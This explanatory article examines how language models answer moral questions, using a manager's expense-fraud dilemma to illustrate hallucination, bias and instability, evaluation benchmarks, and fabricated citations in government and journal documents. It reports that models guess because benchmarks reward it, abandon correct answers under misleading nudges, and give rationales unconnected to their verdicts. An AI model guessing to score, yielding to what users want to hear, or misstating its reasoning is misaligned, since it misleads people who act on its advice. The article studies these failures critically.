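# Hallucination and bias in language models' moral reasoning, and the limits of human correction

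## What happens when someone asks a language model a moral question?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on these models. People use them to draft emails and write code, and also to ask what they ought to do, such as whether to forgive a parent, leave a job, or tell a friend an unwelcome truth. A search engine would return a list of sources for such a question, but a chatbot, as the UK's AI Security Institute notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, gives a single fluent answer.

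A language model's answer to a moral question may rest on invented facts, have a bias the user cannot see, or change the next time the user asks. The usual reassurance is that a person will notice and correct these problems. Judging whether that is likely requires some understanding of where the answer comes from.

### How a model produces an answer

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a function that takes a string of words and returns a probability for every word that could follow. Strictly, the model works with tokens, which are chunks of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Given "The judge sent the thief to", a model puts most of the probability on "prison" or "jail" and very little on "Tuesday".

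Developers set the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model predicts the next word across a huge amount of text, and the training process adjusts the weights slightly after each wrong guess. The text includes many moral discussions, from sermons and advice columns to staff handbooks and forum arguments. After pre-training, the model can therefore continue a moral discussion in many voices, but developers have not yet trained it to favour helpful continuations over cruel ones.

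Post-training narrows the range of answers a model is likely to give. Developers may train the model on sample questions paired with ideal answers. Where a question has a known solution, as in arithmetic, they can also reward the model automatically for reaching it. Moral questions rarely have an agreed answer, so developers rely on preference training, which trains a model towards answers that human raters, or models standing in for them, prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and further training adjusts the chatbot's weights so that it favours answers the second model scores highly.

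The rater can also be a language model. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an example used in training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The company wrote artificial scenarios about relationship advice and had Claude produce two responses to each. A separate copy of Claude then graded the responses against Anthropic's constitution, the company's written statement of how Claude should behave.

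When a user finally types a question, the model computes probabilities for the first word of the reply, and the software draws one word at random according to those probabilities. The software adds this word to the text, and the model computes a new set of probabilities for the word after it. The chance of any complete answer, made of the words w₁ to wₙ, is the product of these steps:

P(answer | question) = P(w₁ | question) × P(w₂ | question, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | question, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

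The same question can get different answers, because the software makes a new random draw for each reply. Suppose that 70% of a model's possible replies to some dilemma end in "report it" and 30% in "keep quiet". Two people who ask in identical words will then get opposite advice 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Each word also depends on the ones before it, so a reply that opens with "Yes" will tend to continue with reasons for yes. Many current models generate working text before the reply, so some reasoning can come before the answer, but the software draws that text in the same way.

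Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always selects the most probable word. The answer can still change over time because, as Chatterji and colleagues note, OpenAI occasionally updates both the weights and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies every query. A user who repeats a question months later may be consulting a slightly different model.

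### A manager, a colleague and some false expense claims

A question is normative when it asks what someone ought to do or value. "What does our policy say about false expense claims?" is a factual question that can be answered by reading the policy. "Should I report him?" is normative, because the manager who asks it still has to decide how much the policy matters against everything else. Anthropic made much the same distinction when it sorted users' conversations, counting questions that begin "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?" as requests for guidance and leaving out requests for objective information. A normative question is also a moral one when other people have a claim on the outcome. Whether to take a better-paid job may depend only on the asker's own interests, and in that case it is not a moral question.

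Take a case in which they plainly do. A manager discovers that a colleague has falsified expense claims to pay for his child's medical treatment, and asks a chatbot whether to report him. A model might well produce something like this:

> Yes, you should report it. His reasons are understandable, but the money belonged to the company, and staying silent would be unfair to everyone who files honest claims. Section 4.2 of the Managers' Code of Professional Conduct requires you to disclose suspected fraud within five working days. Companies rarely dismiss an employee who comes forward early and repays the money, so you could give him a day to come forward himself.

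The first sentence is the verdict, or the answer's conclusion. The appeal to fairness is the rationale, the reasons the model states for its verdict, which may not be what produced it. The next two parts are a cited rule and a factual claim about how companies treat people who own up. These parts need different kinds of checking. Anyone with a copy of the code can look up section 4.2, and checking the claim about dismissals requires employment data, but no reference work can confirm that fairness to honest colleagues outweighs a sick child.

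The manager asked an open-ended question, so the answer doesn't have to be yes or no. The reply above proposes a middle course. Another reply might include questions about how much money is involved, whether the colleague has done it before, or whether the company has a hardship fund. A reply can also express uncertainty, which is sometimes right when the model has only one person's account, as it does here. Anthropic treats an overconfident verdict on a one-sided account as a fault in Claude's answers.

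Researchers often instead describe the case and instruct the model to reply with only "yes" or "no". This makes verdicts easy to count over thousands of cases, and with some models researchers can read the probabilities of the two words directly. But the model can no longer suggest the middle course, set conditions or express doubt. A model that says "yes" in 90 out of 100 forced trials might, if left to write freely, spend most of its reply on how to talk to the colleague first. Forced-choice results are therefore good evidence of how a model decides under that constraint, but weaker evidence of the advice it would give a real manager.

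### Who asks, and in what settings

Hundreds of millions of people could ask a language model a moral question. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues, and *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure of 900 million for early 2026. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,505 US adults, in which 65% had used a language model in the past week. Of the users, 43% had turned to one for major decisions.

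It is harder to tell how much of this is moral advice. The closest estimate comes from Anthropic, which ran an automated classifier over roughly 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026. In about 6% of them, the person asked what to do in their own life. Health and wellness made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Ethics was one of five smaller categories that made up most of the rest. But Anthropic classified each conversation by its most prominent topic, so the expenses question would probably have been counted under careers. Moral questions tend to be part of questions about work, family and money, so a count of conversations labelled "ethics" will miss many of them.

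Other figures for private life look wildly inconsistent at first:

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal reflection, 2024–25 | 1.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude conversations seeking personal guidance, 2026 | about 6% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults who use chatbots for emotional support, 2026 | about 10% |
| Collective Intelligence Project | People in 70 countries who use AI for emotional support or personal issues at least weekly | 42.8% |

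Much of the gap arises because surveys count people and logs count messages. Someone who asks for help with a marriage once a month and with spreadsheets every day counts as one person in a survey, but their questions about marriage are a tiny share of their messages. A small share of a log can still be a large number of messages. At the volume of June 2025, 1.9% of ChatGPT's consumer messages was about 50 million a day. The two surveys differ from each other for other reasons. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) draws on 5,119 adults in one country, whereas the Collective Intelligence Project spread about 1,058 respondents over 70 countries, some 15 in each, and asked about a broader kind of use, so the highest figure deserves the least weight.

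People who use chatbots for companionship commonly ask them for advice about other people. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) estimates that 27% of American adults who use the internet belong to this group. It also reports that 31% of the group had consulted a chatbot on family issues and 26% had used one to explore their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs. In the full survey report, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with others.

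Zheng and colleagues asked specifically about moral advice in two American studies run in 2025, with 695 participants in all. People who prayed and attended services more often also sought moral advice from chatbots more often (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33). A general habit of consulting many sources accounted for most of the link, and seeing chatbots as moral authorities accounted for a smaller part. The data are correlational, so they can't show that religious practice causes people to ask chatbots for moral advice. But they are evidence against the idea that the typical asker has nobody else to turn to.

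Pew Research Center reports that 38% of employed American adults use chatbots for some of their work tasks. Chatterji and colleagues matched work-related ChatGPT messages to a standard list of job activities and found "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" among the five most frequent in nearly every occupation, including management. The manager in the expenses case is therefore using a chatbot in an ordinary way, although neither source counts moral decisions separately.

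The evidence on clinical ethics and public policy comes from the general public. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 49% of language-model users said a model had played a role in managing a medical condition. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found people using chatbots to make their own diagnoses and to understand lab results. These findings are about patients and don't cover doctors or hospital ethics committees, who face questions such as when to stop treatment. On politics, the AI Security Institute estimates that about one in eight UK voters consulted a chatbot around the 2024 general election. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, puts the American share at 8% of adults for the 2026 elections. Neither figure measures how many officials use chatbots to help draft policy.

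People also act on the advice language models give them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of the participants who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 75% reported following its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being.

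### What can go wrong, and who is supposed to catch it

The manager's answer can fail in three ways:

- Hallucination is content that a model presents as fact or as a real source and that is false or made up, as section 4.2 would be if no such code existed.
- Bias is a systematic lean of answers in one direction that the moral facts of the case do not justify, for instance if the model sided with employers whatever the employee had done.
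- Instability is a change in the verdict when nothing morally relevant in the question has changed, so that the manager reads "report it" on Monday and "keep it between the two of you" on Tuesday.

The manager is reading only one reply, so the hallucination is easier to catch than bias or instability, which are patterns across many answers. A single answer can be part of either pattern and still look sensible.

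People can intervene at three points. During training, developers write the principles and raters choose between answers. Next, a reviewer reads the model's output before anyone acts on it. This could be a human resources officer or company lawyer in the expenses case, or an ethics committee in a hospital. Finally, the person who asked the question decides what to believe and do.

In private life, often only the user is there to review a model's answer. Anthropic found users telling Claude that they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 66% said they check a model's accuracy against other kinds of sources, while 73% said they follow its recommendations at least sometimes. But the legal scholar Michele van Eck writes in Wits University's *Advisor, confidant and friend (without benefits)* (2026) that "We forget that we need to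 check". Even a manager who looks up section 4.2 and finds it missing has checked only one sentence of the reply, and still has to decide whether to report the colleague.

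## Which errors matter in ethical advice when there is no agreed answer?

Suppose the manager finds that section 4.2 does not exist and complains that the chatbot gave bad advice. A sceptic could reply that only the citation was bad, because nobody can show that "report him" is the wrong answer. Unlike an arithmetic test, the question of whether to report a man who cheated to pay for his child's treatment has no answer key, and thoughtful people would disagree about it. The sceptic would conclude that if no answer is correct, no answer can be an error.

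Ethical questions usually have no agreed answer, though many researchers have worked as if they did. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test language models on ethics. In 52 of them, the researchers compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the answers of online workers or experts. Snoswell and colleagues argue that such a moral "ground truth" is unattainable outside extreme cases. They draw on the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of reasonable pluralism, which holds that reasonable people can disagree and that a case can have several reasonable responses.

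They also point out that combining people's judgements by majority vote can produce an answer key that contradicts itself. Suppose three raters consider the expenses case. The first thinks that the fraud was serious and that managers must report serious fraud, so votes to report. The second agrees that it was serious but denies the duty, and the third accepts the duty but thinks the fraud was minor, so both vote against reporting. There is then a majority for each of three claims: the fraud was serious, managers must report serious fraud, and this manager should not report it. No rater holds all three.

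But the sceptic's conclusion doesn't follow. The manager received several claims, an argument and a recommendation, and only the recommendation lacks an answer key.

### The parts of an answer that can fail

The table separates nine kinds of error. Some appear in the reply from the first section, and others would need a slightly different reply.

| Error | In the expenses case | Can people check it without settling the moral dispute? |
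|---|---|---|
| False factual premise | Companies in fact dismiss most employees who own up | Yes, with employment data |
| Invented or misquoted rule or authority | Section 4.2 does not exist, or allows thirty days and not five | Yes, by reading the code |
| Misreported moral theory | A reply describes utilitarianism as forbidding silence whatever the consequences | Yes, by reading utilitarians |
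| Morally relevant feature overlooked | The reply contains nothing about the child's treatment if the father loses his job | Mostly, since people on both sides can agree that it matters |
| Missing information not asked for | The reply contains no question about the amount, earlier incidents or a hardship fund | Mostly, by asking whether the information could change the advice |
| Invalid inference | The reassurance about dismissal covers people who repay, and this man has already spent the money | Yes, by checking the steps |
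| Rationale that does not support the verdict | Every stated reason favours leniency, and the verdict is "report him today" | Usually, by comparing the two |
| Unjustified confidence | "Yes, you should" rests on one person's account | Partly |
| Mistaken verdict | "Keep quiet and ask him for a share", or, far more arguably, "report it" | Only in extreme cases |

How much an error matters depends on how much of the advice relies on it. Getting a philosopher's birth date wrong would do the manager no harm. The invented section 4.2 is much worse, because it turns a hard choice into an apparent duty with a five-day deadline. The claim about dismissals also matters, since it supports the suggestion to give the colleague a day to come forward. If it is false, a manager who meant to be kind may persuade him to come forward and he may lose his job as a result.

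An overlooked feature is harder to spot than a false claim, because the reader has to notice an absence. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests separately whether models identify the morally relevant features of a case. Models also had to weigh those features, explain why each one mattered, reach an overall judgement and identify any further information worth seeking. A model can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another. Kilov and colleagues argue that most published test cases make the first task too easy because they include only relevant details. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on cases that mixed relevant features with irrelevant details. Several of the models identified the relevant features less well than ordinary people did.

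The expenses question is tidied up in the same way. The manager mentioned the sick child in one sentence, presumably because it seemed important. An angrier manager might have left that out, and a model could then find out only by asking why the colleague had done it. Snoswell and colleagues found that only three of the 69 papers tested whether models recognise when they need more information. Most researchers present a fixed scenario and collect one reply, so a model that sensibly asks a question can't use the answer.

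Reasoning errors also take more than one form. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) sorts 500 samples of models' written reasoning, all from cases where a model abandoned a correct answer after a misleading nudge. In some samples, the model misdescribed the question. In others, it reasoned correctly but gave the wrong final answer, which a careful reader could catch by comparing the two. On moral questions, an average of 81.6% of the failures were of another kind, in which the model adopted the nudge as a premise. One model, for example, moved from the claim that staying up late to help a boss is commonly accepted to the conclusion that it is morally acceptable. A reader who checks only whether the verdict matches the rationale will miss this kind of error, because the two do match.

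Citing a principle in a rationale does not show that the reasoning is sound. *OMIT the Action* (2026) measures omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting, in cases where philosophers disagree. Under one of its interventions, the bias decreased and the models often invoked duties or principles without being told to, but invoking them was not enough to remove the bias.

A sensible rationale may also have had nothing to do with the verdict. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by the university research lab MINT, describes work by Samway and colleagues (2025) on more than 50 models. The models appealed more to duties when reasoning before they answered a trolley problem, and more to consequences when explaining their answers afterwards. So if the manager asks "why?" after receiving a verdict, the model may give different kinds of reasons from those in its earlier working.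 None of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey tested whether models' justifications were the actual basis for their verdicts.

A reply's confidence can only partly be checked, because people can disagree about how sure anyone should be that fairness outweighs a child's treatment. But some overconfidence is clear whatever one's view on that question. A reply that treats the manager's suspicion as established fact is overconfident whether or not he should report it. A firm "Yes, you should" is also overconfident if the model would recommend silence in 30% of its replies to the same prompt.

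### Marking the reasoning instead of the verdict

If most of these errors can be checked, researchers can grade an answer's reasoning without grading its verdict. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, attempts this by pairing 1,000 moral dilemmas with checklists written by philosophers. A second language model checks each answer against each criterion, including whether it identifies relevant considerations, reasons clearly and avoids harmful advice, so two answers with opposite verdicts can both score well.

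A checklist can still act as an answer key. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) examined 11,450 of the benchmark's criteria and concluded that 44% broke the benchmark's own rule against tying a criterion to one particular line of argument. Some criteria also combined several demands, so an answer could make the right point and still fail. After Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite the flawed criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro review them, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

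Zhu and Lazar read this as evidence that earlier pessimism about models' moral reasoning was overdone. That is plausible, but a more general criterion is also easier to meet. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0%, barely below Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2%. Perhaps small models reason about morals nearly as well as large ones, or perhaps the revised checklist no longer separates good answers from adequate ones. Zhu and Lazar accept that the checklist method cannot test for logical fallacies or for whether a recommendation coheres with the argument behind it. So two of the easiest errors to define remain hard to measure at scale.

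### What would make the verdict itself mistaken?

Philosophers disagree about what it would mean for the advice "report him" to be wrong. *Moral Relativism* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses "moral objectivism" as a near-equivalent term for what many call moral realism. On this view, moral judgements are ordinarily true or false in an absolute sense, and people can sometimes tell which from evidence available to any reasonable, well-informed person. Realists therefore think correct answers exist in principle, though nobody knows them all, and would call a false verdict mistaken even if every rater and every model endorsed it.

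For relativists, whether a moral judgement is true or justified depends on the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. A relativist can still describe a mistake precisely, though people often take relativism to mean that anything goes. Kagan explains in *Answering Moral Skepticism* that if what someone may do depends on the code of their society, and the code permits an act, then anyone who denies that the act is permissible is "simply mistaken". He compares this with nutrition, where what a person should eat varies with their body but a dietician can still get it wrong. If the manager's society puts loyalty to colleagues above loyalty to employers, a model that ranks them the other way has given a mistaken verdict.

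The harder question for a relativist is which group's standards apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more common version of relativism uses the standards of the person making the judgement, and another version uses those of the person being judged. The common version fits a chatbot badly, since a language model does not belong to a society. The relevant standards could be those of the developer, the people who wrote the training text, or the manager who will act on the advice. Some relativists also accept faultless disagreement, in which two people contradict each other and neither is mistaken. That might excuse two chatbots that follow different moral codes, but it is a poor excuse for one chatbot that gives the same manager opposite verdicts on the same question on different days.

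Pluralists, in the sense that matters here, hold that several values count and that no fixed ranking settles every conflict between them. Fairness to honest colleagues, loyalty and the child's health all bear on the case, and reasonable people can weigh them differently. The pluralist calls a verdict mistaken when it falls outside the range that such people could defend. Reporting the colleague at once is inside the range, and so is urging him to confess first. Asking for a share of the money is well outside it. (A pluralist can also be a realist, because how many values there are and whether moral claims are objectively true are separate questions.)

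Most of the errors in the table are errors on all three views. Section 4.2 is missing whichever view is right, and a description of utilitarianism that leaves out consequences is still bad. Even an error theorist, who thinks that all moral judgements are false, can see that a reassurance about people who repay does not cover someone who can't repay. The views differ on the verdict and, to a lesser extent, on which features are relevant, because one society's code may give weight to a family tie that another's ignores.

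This also suggests a more modest target than correctness. Snoswell and colleagues propose that models should be reasonable, which is what people in a diverse society ask of each other. A reasonable agent in their sense reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them with adequate reasons, and is consistent across morally similar situations. Its mistakes are also reasonable, which is useful in practice because people can take precautions against mistakes they can predict.

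### Right answers and right reasons

An answer can pass every check in the table by chance. Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues from several universities address this problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026). The paper distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," said Joshua May, a co-author and philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, in an article explaining the argument on the university's news site (UAB Reporter, 2026).

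A model might recommend reporting the colleague only because the word "falsified" tends to come before the word "report" in its training text. That advice might be good, but the model would also recommend reporting someone who had "falsified" a birthday card as an office joke. Haas and colleagues argue that how a model arrives at good advice matters because competence is probably the best evidence that it will keep performing well at scale, across cases that nobody has tested. For example, a hospital that wanted help allocating organ transplants could not test the model on every patient in advance.

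Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing models for moral competence. The most basic is that an answer may only imitate moral reasoning. Models have trained on the standard moral test questions and commentary about them, so a good answer to a famous dilemma may come from memory. Haas and colleagues recommend new questions, designed so that a model can't do well by guessing what the questioner wants to hear. One of their examples is an unusual case involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

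Another obstacle is the number of considerations that can bear on a case. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent adviser has to respond to morally relevant details and ignore irrelevant ones. Haas and colleagues therefore want researchers to build test questions with replaceable details of both kinds and see which substitutions change the model's answer.

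The remaining obstacle is moral pluralism, meaning broadly that acceptable answers vary between cultures and areas of life. UAB Reporter describes this as a problem that no clever test can solve, and the authors suggest that developing evaluations for particular cultures may take a global effort. An expenses case written for one country may assume things about employers, family duty and who pays for a child's medical care that make little sense in another.

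May does not believe current models have moral competence, though he allows that future ones might. Zhu and Lazar are more optimistic about models' reasoning but grant that their results don't settle whether models reach judgements for the right sort of reasons. So they disagree less than their tone suggests. Zhu and Lazar have evidence that recent models can identify the considerations in a well-defined dilemma, and May asks whether those considerations determine the models' answers.

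### Testing without an answer key

One way to find out is to change the question and watch the verdict. In an invariance test, researchers change only something that should not matter and check that the verdict stays the same. If x is the original question, T(x) the altered version and V the model's verdict, the model passes when

V(T(x)) = V(x)

We can test a model's moral reasoning without knowing the right verdict by changing a morally irrelevant detail, such as a name. Suppose a model recommends reporting a colleague when he is named Mark but staying silent when he is named Peter. A realist who thinks there is one right answer can conclude that one of the two verdicts is wrong, without knowing which. A pluralist might accept both verdicts as reasonable but would still object that the choice between them depended on a name. Either way, something other than the morally relevant considerations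 influenced the answer, so a failed test is evidence against competence.

*Minty's Week in AI*, a research newsletter, describes failures of this kind in work by Vera Demberg and colleagues (Minty, 2026). Models reversed moral judgements after the researchers renamed the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "A" and "B", swapped their order or changed the punctuation.

Random variation complicates the comparison. In the earlier example of a model that recommends reporting in 70% of its replies, two replies to identical wording disagree 42% of the time. If a trivial change of wording lowers that 70% to 40%, a reply to the old wording and a reply to the new one will disagree 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). Attributing all of the 54% to the wording would overstate its effect, while subtracting the 42% would understate it. Researchers can measure the effect more clearly by asking each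 version many times and comparing the shares of replies that recommend reporting, which here differ by 30 percentage points.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. A model that answers "report it" to every question about a colleague would pass because its answers never vary, but it would be useless as an adviser. Similarly, Kilov and colleagues point out that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and could do so with complete consistency.

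Suppose a model is asked a set of yes-or-no questions, each with one right answer, in two wordings. If the verdict flips on 20% of the questions, exactly one verdict in each flipped pair is wrong, so at least 10% of all the verdicts are wrong. If no verdicts flip, the model could be right every time or wrong every time.

Researchers can partly make up for this by also changing details that should matter. The colleague's false claims might total £40 in one version and £40,000 in another, or he might have had written permission from the finance department. People who disagree about whether to report £400 can still agree that a larger sum doesn't weaken the case for reporting, and that permission removes most of that case. If the model gives the same verdict in every version, its consistency isn't evidence of good judgment. But a model could respond correctly to both changes and still give too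 little weight to the child, so passing even the combined tests doesn't guarantee that its verdict is right.

The other limit is that wording carries information. A manager who writes "he falsified his expenses" has described deliberate dishonesty, while "his expenses don't add up" leaves room for a mistake. "Should I turn him in?" suggests a reluctance that "Should I report him?" does not, and calling the man a friend implies an obligation that calling him a colleague does not. A good human adviser would notice these differences and might answer differently, so a researcher who treated the phrasings as equivalent would mistake good judgement for instability.

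The same difficulty arises when a user objects to an answer. According to Minty's summary, Haas and colleagues' proposals include testing whether answers stay stable under pushback. If the manager adds that the company's finance director approved the claims, the model ought to reconsider. But if the manager only repeats "I really don't think I should report him", the reply adds information about what the manager wants to hear and none about the colleague's conduct.

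Test designers therefore have to decide in advance which differences are irrelevant, which is itself a small moral judgement. Almost nobody will dispute that option labels and punctuation are irrelevant, but people may well disagree about the colleague's age, his seniority or his friendship with the manager. The safest changes to test are therefore among the least like the differences between real people's questions. The more natural the rewording, the more carefully someone has to check that the moral question is still the same.

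## How do invented facts, sources and reasons get into moral advice?

The invented section 4.2 is among the most damaging errors in the manager's reply and also among the best understood. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that hallucination begins in pre-training and survives later training because most tests of language models reward guessing.

### Why guessing pays

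A model can learn to spell during pre-training because the same patterns recur across millions of documents, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Company rules pose the same problem. The training text probably contains thousands of sentences such as "Section 3.1 requires staff to declare gifts within ten working days", so a model learns what a rule looks like. But the section numbers and deadlines in any one company's code of conduct are arbitrary, and that code may appear in the training text once or not at all.

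For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Their argument compares writing with marking. A model that wrote only true statements could also serve as a marker, because anyone could sort true statements from false ones by checking whether the model gave them a high enough probability. So a model that would make a poor marker must also be an unreliable writer. When half the statements to be marked are valid and half are random errors, the relationship is roughly:

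error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in marking

This holds when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as they do with birthdays, and when the model's probabilities match the training text overall, as they tend to after pre-training. Hallucination still isn't inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, and replied "I don't know" to anything else, would never hallucinate.

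Post-training could teach a model to reply that way, but the tests developers compete on discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, and nine of them gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, if a model has a 10% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who train and select models for high scores will therefore tend to get models that guess.

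### A penalty for guessing

Kalai and colleagues propose charging for wrong answers and stating the price in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a right one earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

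which is above zero only when p is greater than t. Suppose t is 0.75, so that a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident about section 4.2 can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from citing it, and would do better to reply that it doesn't know. At 80% confidence it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so citing the rule pays.

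The model's confidence also needs to match its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time will keep answering and losing points. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI charts in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pre-training, but less closely after reinforcement learning.

This remedy suits a cited rule because a marker can open the code and look for section 4.2. The marker has no comparable document for checking "you should report him". A developer could use the majority view of human raters as the answer key, but the model would then learn to estimate how likely most raters are to say "report him". That estimate could be accurate even if the majority were wrong.

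The theory of hallucination can't supply the missing answer key either. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the range of documents from which the training text comes. Those documents surely include both "report a colleague who steals" and "never inform on a friend", so neither is a hallucination by that definition. The 2025 paper instead divides answers into valid ones and errors, but somebody still has to decide which are which.

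"I don't know" is also a poor substitute for moral advice, because the manager has to do something, even if only wait. A model can also reply with complete confidence that the case is hard. A model trained with the penalty might stop citing section 4.2 but still open with "Yes, you should report it" as firmly as before.

### Fake sources in work on ethics and policy

In August 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released the Education Accord, a ten-year education plan. According to Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025), one of its 110 recommendations was to give students and teachers "essential AI knowledge, including ethics, data privacy, and responsible technology use". The plan cited at least 15 sources that do not exist. Price (2025), in *Canada*, quotes a CBC report that one of them was a 2008 National Film Board film called *Schoolyard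 Games*.

The province's education department later attributed the false citations to AI and hired a research and editing firm to review every reference, according to The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*. The two professors who led the work said they could only assume the errors happened within government. The minister at the time said the fake citations never affected the recommendations. That may be true, since the professors also consulted education experts, but a reader who finds that a cited source doesn't exist can't tell what, if anything, the recommendation was based on.

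The Independent also found at least four nonexistent sources in the province's health staffing plan, which the consulting firm Deloitte prepared for $1.6 million. One was a supposed study of the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers locally instead of overseas, according to CTV News. A government could more easily base a decision on a study like that than on *Schoolyard Games*.

Ethics journals have published fake references too. Retraction Watch (2025) describes an article in the *Journal of Academic Ethics* about whistleblowers with disabilities in Ethiopian public education. Erja Moore, an independent researcher, tried to read some of the works it cited and found that they didn't exist. AI likely generated those references, though this hasn't been proven. In July 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted an article over fake AI-generated references after an article in *Bioethics*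 exposed them (Leiter Reports, 2026).

These cases don't show how often models invent authorities. That is easier to measure in religious law, because rulings tell people what they ought to do and what a particular jurist wrote can be checked. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, without access to search, on 718 questions based on 38 Islamic legal texts. GPT-5 did best, with 67.65% of its answers correct and 21.25% classed as hallucinations. The benchmark counts every incorrect answer as a hallucination, along with partly correct answers that contain invented content, so the figure would include an answer that confused two real jurists as well as one that made up a ruling.

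GPT-5 was much better at explaining rules than at reciting them. Without worked examples in the prompt, it correctly answered 83% of questions that asked for the reasoning behind a ruling, but only 44% of those that asked it to list the conditions a jurist had set. Elmahjub and colleagues think that models can answer questions about reasons using general knowledge and fluent argument, which help little with exact wording. This is a problem for people seeking advice, because a good explanation makes a misstated rule more believable.

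A mistake in the question can also lead a model to invent an answer. One test question stated that the jurist Abu Hanifa required eight conditions for a *salam* contract, in which the buyer pays now for later delivery. The reference text gives six, but Llama 4 Maverick supplied eight. Six of the nine models tested accepted more than 40% of such false premises, and the worst accepted 86.27%. So a manager who half-remembers a rule and asks "How soon does section 4.2 say I have to report him?" may well get a deadline even if the section sets none.

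Models do better when they only have to choose an answer. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 10,013 multiple-choice questions about the Quran, the recorded sayings of the Prophet and Islamic law. Average scores ranged from 39.8% to 93.8%, with Gemini 3 Flash scoring highest. This is compatible with the poorer results on open questions, since a model that picks from listed options has no opportunity to invent a source, but people who ask a chatbot for guidance rarely provide options.

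A model that often declines to answer can avoid errors, but it also gives few correct answers. In an earlier benchmark described by Elmahjub and colleagues, Gemini declined to answer 90% of questions on Islamic worship and got only 1% wrong. GPT-4o declined less often and was the most accurate model tested, but it answered only 46% correctly in English and 28% in Arabic.

### Why a hallucination rate says little about harm

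A hallucination rate depends on the questions, on whether the model can search, and on what the researchers count. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 questions about orthodontics to five models in May and June 2026, with no search tools. Their broad count includes any answer with a citation that their software could not confirm, even if the database request failed. Their strict count includes an unconfirmed citation only if the searches ran properly and found nothing. Both counts also include other unsupported content, such as a description of a device that does not exist.

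| Model | Answers with a hallucination, broad count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% |

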